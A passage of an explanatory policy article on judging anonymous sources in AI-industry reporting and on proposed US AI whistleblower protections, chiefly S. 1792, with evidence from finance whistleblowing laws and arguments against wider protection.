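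Sources may also serve a faction. The Axios report on handing over control included complaints from AI leaders who were "privately frustrated" by talk of letting machines make decisions. They may sincerely dislike the idea, but some of them compete with Anthropic, which had gone public a week earlier. Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". A source with a selfish motive can still be right. "Deep Throat", the Washington Post's secret source on Watergate, was a senior FBI official who had been passed over to lead the bureau, and much of what he told the paper was right. Good reporters assume that every source wants something and look for evidence that doesn't depend on that source.

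Companies use anonymity too. An executive can tell a reporter on background that a dismissed researcher was careless, and the researcher then has to answer an accusation that nobody has officially made. The Associated Press forbids its reporters to write that someone declined to comment if the story already quotes that person anonymously, because this would mislead readers. In its guidance on anonymous sources, it also tells reporters to resist requests for anonymity from paid spokespeople. In both November reports, Axios attributed the companies' statements to unnamed spokespeople, and its own spokesperson went unnamed in Newsweek, while the Times named Pusateri. Leaving a spokesperson unnamed matters less than a secret briefing, because readers still know which company is responsible for the statement.

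The best argument for withholding an employee's name is that she could be fired for talking to a reporter. A company spokesperson doesn't face that risk, because talking to reporters is her job. Companies can still have decent reasons for speaking on background, such as helping a reporter avoid a technical mistake without disclosing a security weakness.

### Questions to ask of a story

News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news stories* suggests starting with why a source wants anonymity and why they are talking. For a story about an AI company, a reader could ask:

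- What exactly does the story claim happened? "Executives rejected a written warning" is easier to check than "employees are alarmed".
- Did the reporter see a document, and which sentences does it support? A real email in the second paragraph proves nothing about a rumour in the tenth.
- How could the source know? Someone who ran the test is a better witness than someone "familiar with" a debate about it.
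- How many sources are there, do they work at the company, and did they learn the fact separately?
- Who gains if readers believe it? The answer might be a rival, an executive trying to shift blame or an employee who wants the company to slow down.
- Does the company deny the specific claim, or does it only describe its commitment to safety?
- Has another newsroom confirmed the story with its own sources? Ten articles that cite Axios's two dozen sources still rest on one set of interviews.

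## What would the proposed laws change?

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect employees and contractors in every state who warn the government about a serious AI danger. They would be protected even if the company has broken no law and the danger falls well short of a catastrophe. The bill would not protect people who go to the press, and it offers no rewards. Congress does not seem to have passed it by early December 2026. New York City's council is considering a separate plan to pay people who report violations by AI companies.

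### What a worker could report

The bill, S. 1792, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so it would cover small start-ups and companies that use AI but don't develop it, whereas SB 53 applies only to developers of the most powerful models. It protects reports of what it calls AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations. A worker would be protected if she reasonably believes she has found one, even if she is wrong.

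The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo on OpenAI's weak security would fit this definition well, but the bill might not have protected him for sharing it with board members. Inside a company, it protects reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can act on the problem, and OpenAI could have argued that its outside board members did not work for it.

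An AI violation can be any breach of federal law connected with AI, even one unrelated to catastrophic risk. For example, a bank employee could report that lending software was illegally rejecting women. An AI violation can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so judges have had decades to interpret it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The case concerned a police chief who had told the Washington Post that her force had too few officers to keep parks and roads around the capital safe. She eventually won her job back. S. 1792 takes its standard from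 that law but would not protect an AI engineer who spoke to a newspaper.

Under the bill, the worker must also report that someone has failed to respond appropriately to the danger, a condition that federal employees do not face. The bill does not define an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete this condition because a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They slightly overstate the burden when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, since a reasonable belief in both would be enough. But the wording could still leave someone who reports quickly unprotected. If an engineer told her manager about a danger on the day she discovered it and the company dismissed her that evening, it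 could argue that she had no failure to report because it had not had time to respond.

S. 1792 would protect workers who report outside the company to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress, and workers who help with their investigations. It would remove some doubt that SB 53 leaves about reports to members of Congress. But the bill does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it would not have protected anything that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni told METR or Ryan Greenblatt before OpenAI dismissed them.

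### From complaint to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The burden of proof would be similar to California's. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents this as a way around the long delays common in administrative cases.

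Under the bill, a worker must complain to the department before she can sue. That complaint follows the procedures of an airline whistleblower law, which gives people 90 days to file. The bill allows lawsuits for up to six years after the retaliation, with other limits that depend on when the worker learned the facts, but someone who waited a year to complain would apparently lose her chance to sue.

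If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary as back pay, the doubled amount would roughly equal the salary and equity such an engineer had lost.

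No contract could waive these rights. A company could not require a worker to go through arbitration before bringing a claim. Meta used arbitration to keep its dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams away from a judge.

### A contractor's warning

Suppose a California developer pays a contractor $15,000 a month to test an AI agent that runs water-treatment plants. She finds that a faulty sensor can make the agent release chlorine gas, which might kill ten people. She tells the project manager, who decides to sell the agent without fixing it. She then writes to the US Department of Justice, and the developer ends her contract two months early.

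| | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| **Is she covered?** | No, because she is a contractor | Yes |
| **Is the danger serious enough?** | No, because it would harm too few people | Probably, because she can explain how the accident would happen |
| **Does the manager's response matter?** | No | Yes, because she must reasonably believe it was inadequate |
| **What could she recover?** | Nothing | Possibly her contract, plus $60,000, interest and legal costs |

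Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection, so the law's exclusion of contractors may not have been inevitable.

Under the federal bill, if she had written only that AI agents were too unreliable for water plants, the danger might not be specific enough for her to be protected. If the manager had added a warning to the user manual, the developer could call that an appropriate response, and she would have to explain why nobody could reasonably think so. Even if she won, double back pay for two months' work would be only $60,000, so a company that uses short contracts for its most sensitive testing would risk little by ending one.

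### Progress in Congress

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two more senators from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June, 22 groups urged the Senate's health, education and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

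In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

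In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It isn't clear who objected. Broader AI bills were also held up that week. On 29 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, blocked a Democratic safety bill, and the House speaker declined to commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor of S. 1792, had stalled too, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

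A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, could both add and remove protections. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues consider its whistleblower protections a step forward but weaker than Grassley's. For three years, the act would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

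Overriding state AI laws could weaken whistleblower statutes even if Congress left those statutes alone. A Californian who reports that her company ignored its published safety framework is protected today because ignoring it breaks state law. If Congress removed that duty without creating a similar federal one, she would have no violation to report. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups argued that an earlier plan to override state AI laws would eliminate critical protections. The draft has since been split into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers publish safety information and report incidents. If Congress passed both that bill and S. 1792, a developer that failed to do so would be breaking federal law, and any worker could report it.

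In September, Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. By early December, none of the three proposals seems to have become law, and Congress had yet to finish the defence bill. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need the votes of four Republicans.

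### What advocates want to add

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest proposal so far, but they name three gaps. The first affects people who are still deciding whether to report. The bill would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against a protected report, but not from writing one that appears to forbid it. A US government study in March 2026 found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are void, because employees don't know they are void. Sayidali and colleagues therefore want a ban on the clauses themselves, like the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. But companies keep using such clauses, according to Sayidali and colleagues, so a ban may deter them less than its supporters hope.

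The second gap is that the bill covers only people a company pays. Unpaid academics and invited "red-teamers", who attack models to find their weaknesses, depend on access the company can withdraw. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include many external evaluators. Courts would then have to decide what retaliation means for someone who doesn't work for the company. A company may close a tester's account because she broke its terms, because she found something embarrassing, or both.

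The third gap is equity. A court might treat taking back an employee's shares as retaliation, or it might find the value of a private company's shares too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the bill could settle this. That sentence would also need to cover exclusion from share sales, since OpenAI once threatened a former employee with that.

Gitau and colleagues propose several further changes:

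- The bill would protect reports that a company had broken a state law on AI.
- A court would presume that a company had retaliated if it acted within 90 days of a report, unless the company proved otherwise.
- A company that retaliated could pay a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, and managers who did so deliberately could go to prison.
- A foreign worker whose employer withdrew her visa sponsorship in retaliation could stay and work in the United States for up to two years, and longer while her complaint was pending.
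- A worker could go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

The fine would change companies' incentives most. It could reach $100 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, while the penalty in California's general whistleblower law is $10,000. The visa proposal addresses a problem that money can't fix. A worker who has to leave the country may be unable to take back her job even if she wins her case.

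In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin also wants to protect people who report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. She gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. Such protection would help employees who can show a broken promise but not a specific danger.

### Paying for reports

New York City's council speaker, Julie Menin, has sponsored a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the penalties that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Business Times. The SEC already runs a similar programme for finance, in which whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected when the total exceeds $1 million.

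S. 1792 does not offer whistleblowers rewards. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers them only alongside rules for a whole industry, which it has not yet written for AI. Rewards also depend on the company having to pay a penalty, because the whistleblower receives a share of it. The contractor who warned about chlorine would get no reward if selling the faulty agent broke no law.

Rewards for reporting AI companies could also be too small to persuade the best-paid staff. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million, and a 30% reward from that would be $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked at least $1.7 million in equity. But $300,000 could matter a great deal to a contractor or a junior employee who holds no shares.

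### What happened in finance

Supporters of whistleblower laws often cite the money recovered through whistleblowers' reports. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. Luskin writes that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. The Office of Senator Grassley's *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026) puts the total recovered under the Act since 1986 at about $85 billion. These totals do not show how much the rewards added, because investigators would have found some of the frauds themselves and some whistleblowers would have come forward without a reward.

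Economists have tried to isolate the effect of rewards on whistleblowing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their staff can often claim rewards under the False Claims Act. These rewards may explain some of the gap, but fraud may also be easier for staff to see in a hospital's bills than in a bank's accounts.

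The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's whistleblower rewards and strengthened protection against retaliation. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that already faced similar state laws with companies for which the Act was a greater change. Fraud became 12% to 22% less likely in the second group, relative to the first. Because the Act changed rewards and protection together, the study doesn't show which mattered more.

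Protection alone has a less encouraging record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees of listed companies who report fraud, and it sends their complaints through the Labor Department, as S. 1792 would. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals in the first three years of decisions. Some claims were surely weak, but many failed on technical grounds. Gitau and colleagues report that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, a gap Congress closed in 2010. For AI workers, S. 1792's definition of who is covered could therefore matter as much as its more ambitious provisions.

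The evidence from finance applies best when an AI company lies. An employee who can prove that a company faked its test results has much the same kind of proof as one who finds false accounts, and a regulator can penalize the company. The finance evidence is a poorer guide to warnings about what a future model might do. A fraud has usually already happened when someone reports it, but a predicted accident may never happen, and nobody will know whether the warning prevented it. The studies also measured fraud, penalties or court decisions, not whether the reports prevented deaths.

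### The case against wider protection

S. 1792 seems to have attracted little public criticism from industry. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that "at most" it does not go far enough. But broader protection would have drawbacks, and the bill addresses some of them better than others.

False and trivial reports take time to check. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. AI could attract people who file as many, especially if the government paid for tips. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could also file a weak safety report to make herself harder to dismiss, and a 90-day presumption of retaliation would make that more tempting. The requirement of a reasonable belief in a specific danger should exclude the weakest reports. A company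 that had recorded an employee's poor work before she reported would also have a good defence. Insiders could catch some mistakes before they report, because AIWI runs a service, Third Opinion, that lets them put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

Reports can also spread trade secrets or dangerous details. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers have to balance competing interests, and argues that S. 1792 protects employers' legitimate ones. The bill leaves the balance rather unclear. It protects only a "lawful act" and gives no immunity for revealing a trade secret, while the existing federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law. An engineer who gave Congress a model's design to explain a legal but dangerous flaw might keep her retaliation claim or face a lawsuit from her employer. A separate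 risk for the company and the public is that she could send instructions for misusing the model to any of more than 500 congressional offices, some of which may be poor at keeping secrets.

A single expert body with secure systems could reduce both risks. It could accept a short summary first and ask for technical details only if it needed them, and Congress could grant workers immunity for anything they told the body in confidence. The European AI Office's reporting tool already works partly this way. One body would be easier to secure than hundreds of offices, but a hostile government could also control it more easily, which is a reason to keep Congress as a second recipient.

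Staff may become less candid if they think a colleague could report what they write. Safety researchers need to speculate about how a model might fail, and a half-serious message about disaster can look terrible to an outsider. Researchers might therefore write less down, which would make real dangers harder to find. S. 1792 protects internal reports, which gives worried employees a reason to start with a colleague who understands the context. New York goes further, with a rule that employees should normally tell a supervisor first.

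For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from clients of NAVEX, whose service Anthropic also uses. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines. This offers some reassurance, but the reporting may not have caused the better outcomes, since well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws. The study also did not measure what employees stopped writing to each other. Still, it gives managers little reason to treat a large number of reports as a sign of trouble.

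The hardest objection to answer is that the government may not be able to judge the reports. The Labor Department knows about retaliation, but under S. 1792 it would also have to decide whether an engineer's fear about an AI system was reasonable. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) lists duties for the agencies that receive reports as good practice, but S. 1792 creates no such duties and no new agency.

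The Democratic bill that Cruz blocked in September would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set standards and get access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Such a board could test a model itself to check a worker's warning. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". Congress could address part of his concern by letting an expert body investigate reports and publish advice without the power to block a release. Without such a body, the contractor in the earlier example could win her retaliation case while the faulty agent kept running water plants.
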